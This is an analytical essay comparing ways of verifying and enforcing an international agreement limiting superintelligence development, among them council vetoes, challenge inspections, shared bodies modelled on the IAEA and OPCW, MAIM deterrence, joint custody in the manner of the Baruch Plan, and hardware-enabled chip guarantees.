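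The draft's requirement for agreement between the two powers has opposite effects on training runs and inspections. A training run in the middle band doesn't start if they disagree, so the requirement favours caution there. But inspectors also can't enter a suspicious site unless both powers agree, which favours the accused.

### An accusation against a council member

Suppose A and B are the two council members, and A's satellites photograph the large unlisted building in B. Under Article XI, A would notify B, the council and the head of the technical body. B would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain the building. If A was still not satisfied, it could ask the council to help adjudicate and could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

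B can block that inspection because Article X requires consensus in the council, and the articles on the council, inspections and disputes don't require an accused member to step aside. If B let the inspection go ahead, it would have to grant access within 24 hours but could still object to individual inspectors, because both the accuser and the accused must approve the team. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the drafters' model for these visits, makes an inspection much harder to stop.

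B can probably block the verdict too. Article XI lets the council order extra monitoring, make a violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force, but only if the council "determines there was a violation". That determination looks like a proactive decision, which needs B's agreement. MIRI's own summary of the draft describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". The council could be neutral on a complaint by Brazil against India, provided neither Washington nor Beijing cared much who won, but not on a complaint by one council member against the other.

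If B lost its vote, A would decide alone, as in an agreement built around a single power, so the judge wouldn't be neutral. The draft allows the council to add members, and a larger council would still have several judges if the accused stepped aside. But both founders would have to agree to admit the new members.

The veto leaves A with plenty of other evidence. At declared sites, A has the registers, the technical body's monitoring data and its own inspectors, who must approve B's medium-sized runs in person. Everywhere else, it has satellites and informants. B must not deliberately hide things from the satellites, and members must offer asylum to whistleblowers. These methods are weakest inside secret or military buildings, where a cheat would most likely go. If B refused a visit, A would become more suspicious, although B might have an innocent reason to keep A's inspectors out of a military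 site.

A could then act alone. Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" where there is "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes. The article doesn't assign anyone else to decide whether the evidence is credible, so A decides. A may use force only as a last resort and, unless time is short, must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also publicly explain its target, its purpose and the conditions on which it will stop.

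The council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise A if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate. But this finding presumably needs consensus too, so A can block it, just as B can block a finding that it cheated. Each government is left with its own verdict, much as the United States and Russia were in 2019.

Article XII also calls on members not to retaliate against a protective action that meets the article's requirements, but B would deny that A's action met them. The rule might still keep other countries from joining B's retaliation, and B might accept a cyberattack on a cooling system more readily than an airstrike. But if B has nuclear weapons, A would be relying on B's restraint when B felt most wronged.

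Time is also short, because with 10,000 H100s, B could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, before its explanation was due. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling. They also left some margin by setting the ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous.

At the start, the draft has the United States and China judge each other and jointly judge every other country. Brazil or India, for example, would have no vote on the council, so the two powers together could order an inspection of its sites and find it in breach. Article XII would give Brazil the same right as A to act on credible evidence, but Brazil could do little with that right against either power.

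Leaving the agreement would be harder than leaving the INF Treaty. A departing member must give a year's notice, hand over or disable its covered chips, and remain subject to protective actions afterwards. The drafters admit that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. It is hard to see who would make the United States or China surrender its chips.

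### Taking turns as inspector and inspected

At a declared data centre, A and B might be able to reduce how much they can disagree about. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes equipment for this. The working paper, also from MIRI, calls the state whose data centre is under inspection the prover and its rival the verifier. In an agreement between A and B, each would be the prover at home and the verifier in the other's data centres. A check would go as follows:

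1. Devices on the prover's network cables convert passing traffic into hashes, short codes that tie the prover to its data without revealing them. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must feed the original data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
3. One computer that the prover trusts and another that the verifier trusts each check the data against the hashes, repeat the work and test it against the agreed rules.
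4. The computers compare results, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

Neither state has to trust a chip that the other made. Each relies on its own machine, and both inspect the simple optical parts that control where data can go. The verifier learns whether the work broke a rule, but it doesn't see the prover's models or customers' data. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

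The scheme doesn't need to catch everything. A state that wants to cheat in secret is deterred if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

Random checks can make the first term large. If the verifier examined one record in a hundred, it would miss a violation spread over 500 records less than 1 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). This assumes that the hashes cover all the work and that examining any record of the violation would reveal it.

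Some findings would need hardly any judgement. A prover that can't produce data matching one of its own hashes has failed the check. But if a repeated calculation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in a chip. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such error as cheating, but a prover that could blame every error on a malfunction would have less to fear from getting caught.

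The prover could also stop a damaging result from leaving the room by making its computer disagree with the verifier's. This would work like B's veto on the council, except that Cankaya treats the disagreement itself as grounds for an investigation. The two states would agree in advance how many faults to tolerate. The paper leaves open what an investigation would involve, which Cankaya calls "a partly political question".

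Cankaya also recommends adding at least one more computer, which a third party trusts. It could help show which of the other two was wrong. But if A and B agreed to accept its answer, the third party would be settling their dispute, and the rivals would no longer be judging only each other.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals could also judge each other without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals are heading towards a standoff like the nuclear one, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

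The argument supposes that A and B are rival states and that B builds a superintelligence. If B loses control of it, A's survival is at risk, and if B keeps control, A faces a rival with overwhelming power. A is better off disabling the project in both cases, and B would reason the same way about a project in A. Since each knows this, neither should expect to finish a bid for superintelligence, and both have less reason to start one. The means of disabling a project escalate from spying and covert sabotage of training runs to cyberattacks on power supplies and, in the end, missile strikes on data centres.

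MAIM gives all four jobs to each rival. Rival A monitors rival B's projects, decides which of them are threatening and responds, and its readiness to respond is the guarantee. This requires no negotiation, which is an advantage while Washington and Beijing are far from a treaty, but it also leaves them without an agreed limit. MIRI's draft at least gives both powers a number and a register to argue about. Under MAIM, A might see a model as a bid for superintelligence when B considers it an ordinary commercial model.

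*Superintelligence Strategy* partly addresses the danger of error and escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI and to make the ladder of escalation clear in advance. They also propose expanding the range of cyberattacks that can disable a project, so that a state doesn't have to begin with missiles, and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

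*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but sets out several limits. One is that sabotage would probably slow AI development without stopping it for good. That matters much more to someone who wants a permanent ban than to someone who wants a few years to negotiate or do safety research. Another is that deterrence risks military escalation, which the cyber options are meant to make less likely.

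The paper's third objection undermines that remedy. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Developers already have good reasons to improve their security, because they want to prevent theft of their models. That added security could weaken the milder forms of deterrence. Governments could look for new ways to get in, but neither side would know how long those would work.

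Historical precedents give MAIM limited support. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for protective action: the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that powerful states will attack a programme they fear, sometimes based on their own judgement. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both do, so a strike by either on the other's data centres would be much more likely to provoke retaliation, and each government may doubt that the other would actually attack.

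### A coalition of middle powers

Two superpowers might also tolerate each other's projects, for instance because each hopes to win. Other countries would then face the dangers without a say. Under one proposal, middle powers, which have economic weight but little prospect of winning an AI race, would form a coalition to deter superintelligence projects everywhere, including in the United States and China. Members would give up such projects and restrict trade with countries that pursued them. In an extreme case, they would claim a right to act in self-defence.

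Such a coalition could have leverage over new chips. As MIRI points out, TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan withheld equipment and parts together, they could slow the growth of computing power in both superpowers. But they couldn't remove the chips already in American and Chinese data centres, which might be enough for a dangerous run.

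The members would have to decide for themselves whether a project had crossed the line. A superpower that never signed their agreement can't breach it, so they would be judging whether its project threatened them. If each member decided alone, the Netherlands might stop its exports while South Korea kept selling. If the decision had to be unanimous, one reluctant government could protect the superpower. A majority vote would be quicker, but the outvoted members would still have to impose costly restrictions on a major trading partner.

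A superpower would be unlikely to see the coalition as impartial, since the same countries would be accusing it, judging it and claiming to be its potential victims. The members would also find some projects much easier to judge than others. South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for military protection and much of their intelligence, and the US government is unlikely to share evidence against an American project. The two countries would have to rely on their own spies, on what the companies publish and on American employees willing to talk.

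## The case for a shared verification body

A shared verification body is a standing organisation, answerable to several states, that monitors an agreement and may also judge compliance with it. Its main attraction is that rivals, and the countries watching them, would base their arguments on the same facts.

The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests that led to the Joint Verification Experiment shows how rivals can go wrong without a shared verification body. American officials judged the seismic signals from Soviet tests by experience at their own test site in Nevada, where the deep rock absorbs much more seismic energy than the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, so they largely overestimated the size of the tests. European authorities, who knew the geology of their own continent, thought the signals were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit, according to *Assessing Compliance with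 Arms Control Treaties* (2007), written by a group of specialists for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The United States may have been sincere in accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but it was relying on its own analysis.

Governments made a more harmful mistake over Iraq. Before the 2003 war, they used satellite images and informants to allege that it had illegal weapons. United Nations inspectors gained extensive access in 2002 and found none, and exhaustive searches after the war found none either. International inspectors can also be badly wrong. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied full safeguards in Iraq but largely failed to notice a nuclear weapons programme there. A shared body may well miss a violation, but it has less reason than a rival to conclude wrongly that one has occurred.

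State B might also admit a joint organisation's inspector to a building that it would never open to state A's intelligence officers. The inspector still has a nationality, and perhaps ties to a home government, but takes orders from an organisation that B helps to run.

A shared verification body gives smaller states a say that they would lack on the founding council in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) divides its 41 council seats among the world's regions. The IAEA's board has 35 seats. The outgoing board fills 13 of them with countries it considers advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. A similar formula for AI would keep the United States and China permanently on the board without letting them run it alone.

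Those other countries matter to enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that even a deal between Washington and Beijing would depend on the states that host relevant chips, cloud services and parts of a distributed training run. If A asks Malaysia to stop its data centres from renting chips to B, Malaysia has to take A's word that B cheated. Malaysia could more easily act on a finding by an organisation it belongs to, and B would find it harder to dismiss that finding as politics.

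### Who makes the finding

The weakest body would report facts and leave each government to judge them. A stronger one would also decide whether a party had broken the agreement. The strongest could also order a remedy, such as requiring B to shut down a cluster. Existing organisations are hard to sort this way because their staff and their member states do different jobs.

The organisation set up to implement the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes closest to reporting only facts. Its monitoring system has 337 facilities to detect explosions and sample the air, although the treaty has never come into force. Under the treaty, member states make the final judgement about compliance. According to GCSP, both this treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention bar the technical staff who collect and analyse the data from drawing conclusions about compliance.

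At the OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the member states decide whether a member has broken the treaty. Inspectors send a factual report to the council, which considers whether non-compliance has occurred. A substantive decision needs 28 votes, two-thirds of all council members. The conference of all the members can then suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and take a grave case to the UN Security Council. In a notable exception to the rule that experts stay out of the verdict, the members voted in 2018 to create a staff team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

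IAEA inspectors report suspected breaches to the agency's director general, who passes the reports to the board. The board can find a state in breach by a simple majority of the governments voting, as it did with Iran in June 2025. It then calls on the state to correct the problem, which on paper amounts to ordering a remedy. If the state doesn't, the board can cut off the agency's assistance, and the full membership can suspend the state's privileges by a two-thirds vote on the board's recommendation. But the board can't force a state to comply. It reports the breach to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

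Argentina and Brazil set up a smaller organisation in 1991, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites, but they all work for a joint secretariat. If the records and the material don't match, the secretariat reports to a commission. The commission has two members from each country, so neither government can outvote the other. It informs the country concerned, which must correct the problem. If one country commits a serious breach, the other may suspend the agreement or leave it. The IAEA also inspects both countries under a four-party agreement, so an outsider has a chance to notice if the two become too lenient with each other.

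In all four organisations, experts establish the facts and governments or their appointees decide whether anyone has broken the rules. GCSP found no arms control treaty that lets one party take another to an independent court for a binding judgement. The standard IAEA safeguards agreement comes close, since it sends some disputes to arbitration, but it exempts the board's finding that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. An accused state would most want to contest that finding.

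The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never uses the words "compliance" or "non-compliance". The IAEA checks compliance with each state's safeguards agreement, which is mostly about accounting for nuclear material. By 2007 it had found several states in breach of those agreements, but nobody had formally found any of them in breach of the treaty itself. Drafters of an AI agreement could create the same gap. A body assigned to check chip registers might be able to find that B's register was wrong but not that B had trained a forbidden model.

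### How an inspection starts

States often care more about whether inspectors can get access than about the final verdict. The treaties handle access very differently.

| Rule | Who can start an inspection | What stops it | Timing | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency, if it thinks a state's information is inadequate | The state's refusal, though the board can demand access | No fixed deadline | One in Romania in 1992, at its government's invitation; one request to North Korea in 1993, which refused |
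| OPCW challenge inspection | Any member, for any site in another member state | Three-quarters of the council (31 of 41) voting against it within 12 hours | Access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country | No known request since the convention took effect in 1997 |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | Any member | Fewer than 30 of 51 council members voting for it | Vote within 96 hours of the request, arrival within six days of it | None, because the treaty is not in force |
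| ABACC inspection | The joint secretariat, under agreed procedures | Nothing at sites under routine inspection; an even split could stall a disputed case | Regular visits, some at short notice | Routine since the early 1990s |

The voting rules in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Article IV of the test-ban treaty differ most in the effect of an abstention. Under the chemical weapons rule, only votes against an inspection can stop it, so abstaining helps the accuser. Abstaining helps the accused under the test-ban rule, because 22 members can block an inspection by not voting.

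Suppose that councils organised in each of these ways must decide whether to inspect B's unlisted building. About two-fifths of the members want an inspection, about a quarter oppose it, and the rest, which sell goods to both countries, abstain.

Under the chemical weapons rule, A and B can't vote on the request. Of the other 39 members, perhaps 16 favour the inspection, 10 oppose it and 13 abstain. Blocking the inspection takes 31 votes, so it goes ahead, and inspectors could be inside within about a week. If B's 10,000 H100s began a 30-day run on the day of A's complaint, the run would be about a quarter complete by then.

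The same division of opinion would defeat the request under the test-ban rule, which requires 30 votes in favour, because the request would get about 20. The team would have to stop its preparations for departure.

Under the IAEA's rules, A would have no formal right to order a visit. It could give its satellite images to the agency's staff, who would ask B to explain the building and could then request a special inspection. If B refused, the board could demand access by a vote of about 14 to 9, since abstentions don't count. B might still refuse. In North Korea's case, about seven weeks passed between the agency's request and the board's finding of breach. A delay that long would give B time to finish the run and move the model elsewhere.

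An agency like ABACC would work well at data centres that B had declared, because A's nationals would already visit them regularly as employees of the joint secretariat. The unlisted building would be harder, because if B's two commissioners claimed that it housed a weather service and A's two disagreed, the commission could not settle the matter and the two governments would again have to judge each other. Argentina and Brazil could still turn to the IAEA, but A and B would need an outside organisation of their own.

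An inspection wouldn't guarantee A a verdict either. The OPCW's council can't easily block an inspection, but it would need 28 votes to find a breach afterwards, 12 more than the 16 members who wanted the inspection could provide. A would still gain something, because every member state receives the inspectors' final report under the convention. Malaysia could read it and restrict B's access to chips without waiting for the council.

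Inspectors might also learn very little. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access", under which a state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by, for example, covering sensitive equipment or logging off computer systems. This is reasonable at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in tanks and pipes. In a data centre, the same measures could hide the activity the inspectors came to check, so an AI treaty could not simply copy the clause.

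No one knows how the generous chemical weapons rule would perform either, because no state is known to have used it. GCSP noted in 2007 that states are reluctant to request challenge inspections. An accuser may fear retaliation, exposure of its sources, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but the lack of requests doesn't show that it has. States have made many challenge inspections under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the Vienna Document on military exercises, where such visits were a more ordinary part of military relations. An AI agreement might make inspections similarly routine by giving each member a yearly quota of short-notice visits, so that requesting one wouldn't amount to an accusation.

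### What 33 earlier treaties suggest

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The data come from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, where the three took part in a research sprint in April 2026. They sorted the inspectors into those whom the parties sent to check each other, those who worked for an organisation that the treaty created, and those borrowed from an existing organisation. They then compared how often different features appeared together.

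Their first finding is that multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties, which nearly always relied on the parties' own inspectors. Two states can manage visits to each other, but visits among dozens of states are hard to coordinate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see "strong historical precedent" for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty. The precedent is weaker than the tenfold difference suggests, because a little over half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use them.

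Second, all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means, and all seven that prohibit concealment, come from bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI treaty with a non-interference clause would be new. The clause would let A keep watching B's power lines from orbit while a shared body handled the inspections, and A would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that stopped it from watching.

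Institutions also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as parties inspecting each other. The IAEA, for example, uses cameras and seals that send data from declared facilities between visits. Continuous monitoring of compute would suit an organisation with a permanent staff and budget better than two governments that take turns to visit.

These patterns show how governments designed treaties, not whether institutional inspectors caught more cheats. Bilateral treaties also differ from multilateral ones in many ways besides who inspects. Most of the bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which had unusually good satellites and unusually strong reasons to check.

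Two companion pieces from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala (both 2026) are less encouraging. The first found that multilateral settings produced weaker verification than bilateral ones, even for equally dangerous weapons. It attributes this to political conditions and recommends that designers concentrate on how deeply inspectors can look and what triggers a visit. The second counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Most of the organisations that an AI treaty might imitate date from the Cold War or just after it, and governments have shown little interest in creating more.

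### Proposals for AI

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and outlines a "conditional AI safety treaty". Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. They would also evaluate models at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. A developer would have to convince the institutes that its model did not pose an unacceptable risk, and stop development if they decided that it did.

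The institutes therefore judge, but it is a little less clear who enforces. The paper's summary gives the international network of institutes "authority to pause development", whereas its recommendations make the states that join the treaty ultimately responsible for any pause. If the states are responsible, B's government would have to stop a project in B, perhaps one it was paying for.

The judging may also be less shared than it sounds, because safety institutes are national bodies. Scholefield and colleagues accept that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so they want the institutes to recognise one another's results. A would then rely on B's institute to judge B's model. That could work between Britain and the United States, whose institutes have tested models together, but between A and B it comes close to letting each party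 judge its own case. In 2025 China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

The proposal provides for an international institution that might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion and the risk of conflict. Its inspectors could watch the tests in B's institute or bring their own tests. Without such an institution, each party would judge for itself whether the treaty's shared standard had been met.

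Under an earlier plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues also review, a single International AI Organisation would certify whether each state's rules met international standards. To keep its own certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so members would enforce the organisation's judgements through their markets. Because the organisation would assess national regulation, it wouldn't need to examine every model, but a state with excellent rules and a secret military project might still pass.

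*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for designers of AI agreements from five existing security arrangements, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls. It compares their purposes, powers, governance and responses to violations, but doesn't assign judging or enforcement to a particular AI body. In the IAEA, one of the five cases, the board judges compliance, but any serious penalty has to come from the Security Council or individual states. The paper's recommendations include balancing power between countries and adapting to fast technical change. The IAEA's reserved seats are one attempt to balance power.

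Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that takes its institutional form from the OPCW and much of its technical design from the test-ban network. Its first layer, a Global AI Monitoring Network, would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and would also inspect sites in response to anomalies or members' requests. Some unusual computing patterns would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The organisation would have strong monitoring powers, but the proposal doesn't specify who would rule on breaches or punish them.

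The most recent proposal comes from two law professors, Martin and Kelly. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), maintains that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. If both governments already gain from restraint, each can help enforce the deal by threatening to end it, and the auditor's main task is to reassure them. But a treaty like this would still have to specify whether the auditor only reports or also judges, and who acts on the result.

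### Capture, secrets, delay and staff

Large members can dominate a shared body without breaking any of its rules. They pay much of its budget, supply it with intelligence and pressure smaller members before a vote. GCSP describes the councils that decide on compliance as political bodies, where considerations unrelated to the case can protect a guilty party. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have historically left formal challenge inspections unused when a great power backed the suspect. If A and B were themselves the great powers, other members would have even more reason to keep quiet.

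This is why Andersson Sundén and colleagues want automatic triggers. If power use at a site jumped beyond an agreed level without a matching declaration, inspectors would visit without any government having to accuse B. The members would still have to agree on the level, and A and B would both bargain hard over it. *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a seismologist's estimate, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Still, states may find it easier to bargain over a trigger before anyone is accused than over inspecting a particular building afterwards.

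Inspectors may also learn more than they need to. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, and argues that the usual problems of verification would make each other worse. Each extra check could expose valuable information, but limiting checks would leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the deal could use to demand more of them. Better AI would help inspectors spot violations, but it would also help them infer secrets from harmless data.

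Chemical companies had similar fears. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention spent years consulting them and visiting their plants before settling on inspection rules that the industry could accept. But talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, partly because companies and defence laboratories worried about their secrets and partly because a violator can work with quantities small enough to hide in a closet. A frontier data centre is much harder to hide, so AI is closer to the chemical case, at least while dangerous training needs thousands of chips.

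Technical methods, such as chips that attest to their own use, could reduce what the inspectors see. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) treats proof-based methods as a complement to human oversight and infrastructure checks, and calls for research on them that both countries can trust. It also cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity. A shared body would be a good place for that research, because neither A nor B would want to install equipment that the other had designed alone.

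Delay is easier to fix for inspections than for verdicts. A council can set a 12-hour limit for objections, as the chemical weapons rule does, or let a preset trigger start the inspection without a vote. Continuous monitoring also gives inspectors information to work from when an alarm goes off. But governments must still vote to find against B. Scholefield and colleagues avoid this for individual models by letting technical institutes decide. This gives officials whom no foreign voter chose the power to halt a very expensive project.

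Staffing could be the hardest practical problem. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most careers to seven years, which forces experienced people to leave. The work would also be more difficult. A chemical inspector can often check whether a banned substance is present, but an AI inspector may have to decide whether a capability is dangerous, using methods that need revision every 6 to 24 months.

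Wasil and colleagues suggest that an international research project could attract technical talent to the institutions that oversee an agreement. Scholefield and colleagues would leave audits of security and management to accredited private firms, which would free public experts for the sensitive tests. Private firms could also spread the cost. But an auditor who hopes for a job at the company under inspection has a conflict of interest that an international contract doesn't remove. Few AI experts would lack such prospects.

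A body of states also has no direct power over companies. The OPCW is worried that AI tools could help people design chemical weapons, but it can't make a developer in San Francisco submit its evaluations for outside review, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes but AI Companies Are Not Answering* points out. An AI inspectorate would depend on each member to pass laws requiring data-centre owners to admit inspectors promptly. If B signed the treaty but never passed such a law, an owner there could legally turn inspectors away, even if they arrived on time with the council's approval.

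## The case for joint custody and built-in enforcement

A shared body still has to judge what its members do with their own machines, but joint custody and built-in enforcement would leave it less to judge. Under joint custody, the parties own the excluded computing power together, so a state that runs a large cluster of its own breaks the agreement whatever the cluster is for. Under built-in enforcement, the chips block forbidden work, so nobody has to prove afterwards that it took place.

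### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed joint custody of nuclear energy in 1946. In March, a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, reported to the State Department on how to control the atomic bomb. The board doubted that inspectors could police a simple ban, because reactors could serve power stations or bombs and inspectors would have to work out which a government intended. It wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to plutonium plants, and to license safer work. Any plutonium plant outside the authority would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

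The same approach would settle most of the argument about B's unlisted building. If only a joint organisation could lawfully run 10,000 H100s together, inspectors would need to count the chips but wouldn't need to find out whether B had used them for weather forecasts or for training.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his presentation on 14 June 1946, Baruch added a demand for swift penalties for violations such as building a bomb or seizing the authority's plants, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The permanent members of the Security Council would have kept their veto on other matters. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

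The Soviet Union objected to the plan's sequence, its ownership rules and the loss of the veto. It would have had to reveal its uranium and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The authority would have owned mines and plants on Soviet soil, and the Soviets expected the United States and its friends to dominate it, as they then dominated the UN. Without a veto, the Soviet Union also could not have stopped them from punishing it. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and that the veto stay.

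In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet consent, which the Soviet Union never gave, and in August 1949 it tested a bomb. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version, since he had a bomb project under way and spies inside the American one. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about how a joint authority would have performed. The negotiations do suggest that joint ownership leads states to argue about judging earlier, since each wants to know before joining who will control the authority and who has to disarm first.

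Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a slightly different version of that dispute. The United States and China both have advanced models and large data centres, so neither would be giving up its only chance to catch up, as the Soviet Union would have been. But both would have a lot to hand over, and whichever thought it was ahead would want the other to go first.

### Joint control of frontier computing

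The closest AI equivalent of Baruch's authority is an international monopoly, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The consortium would have the sole right to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would forbid such work everywhere else.

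Members could fairly easily check what happened inside such a project. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because joint institutions normally show their members how they use members' contributions. One precedent they cite is the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 put the heavy industry of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority. But A would also want to know that B had no second project at home, and it couldn't learn that from the joint project's records.

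A more recent plan models its institutions on the Coal and Steel Community and its deterrence on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff in which rivals threaten to disable each other's projects. An international organisation would concentrate most frontier compute at a few secure sites, starting with the largest existing training centres, and supervise all AI research above a compute threshold at those sites. It could penalise a member by withdrawing access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power, with heavier penalties requiring more votes.

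The member states would keep their own means of halting the work. A large minority, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off computing sites remotely. In an extreme case, a state with suitable weapons could destroy a site, so the organisation would build its sites far from cities.

The organisation would therefore both guarantee the agreement and judge compliance, but enough of its members could overrule it to stop a project. If it had 20 members with equal votes, six could halt a project that the other 14 considered safe. Those six could stop a dangerous project that the majority wanted to protect, but they could also stop a harmless one because of a grievance about trade. The rule makes sense if missing a dangerous project would be much worse than stopping a safe one. The Coal and Steel Community also let a government appeal to a separate court if the executive found it in breach. An AI organisation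 could copy that safeguard, though a court would take much longer to rule than a switch would take to stop a project.

A host government might also seize a joint site. Lilienthal's board wanted to spread nuclear plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil wouldn't gain a large lead and would still need time to make bombs. If a host seized a data centre, the other members would have less warning, because the host would have working chips at once and perhaps a finished model. The other members could switch off the chips, but they couldn't recall a copy of the model that the host had already moved elsewhere.

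### Chips that check their own work

With built-in enforcement, B can keep its chips without sharing ownership, but each chip carries equipment that can prove or restrict what B does with it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the two parts of one detailed proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). A guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip's work and checks it against a set of rules. A secure enclosure protects the equipment from tampering.

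In the design they propose for the strongest guarantees, the guarantee processor sits on the path by which data enters and leaves the AI chip, so nobody has to trust the chip's own account of its work. A limit on training runs could then operate as follows:

1. The parties load a rule, for example that no training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Each guarantee processor measures its own chip's share of the work.
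3. The processors exchange encrypted messages and add up the shares. Otherwise 10,000 chips could each perform a modest 10²⁰ operations and reach the limit together.
4. If the run stays below the limit, the processors sign a statement that it did. The statement doesn't reveal the model or its training data.
5. If the run is about to pass the limit and the agreement provides for enforcement, the processors block further work.

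If the chips only supply proof, their enclosure only has to make tampering leave traces that an inspector can find, but if they also enforce the rule, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rule. Otherwise B could obey until it decided to leave the agreement, then break open its chips and use them freely.

The processors could block work based on features they can measure, such as an oversized training run or further training of a model that lacks a signed safety test. Blocking work based on its purpose would be much harder. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that misuse often depends on what someone does with a result. The same computation might find a software flaw that a defender repairs or an attacker exploits.

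### Who may change the rules

In the companion report, Aarne and Petrie explain how states could share control of the rulebook. The factory would store the digital keys of a few "approvers", probably major states or blocs, in every guarantee processor. The processor would accept a new version of the rules only if all the approvers had signed it. Each version would expire after a set time, such as three months, and a chip would lock if its owner hadn't installed a newer version by then. If the approvers couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones.

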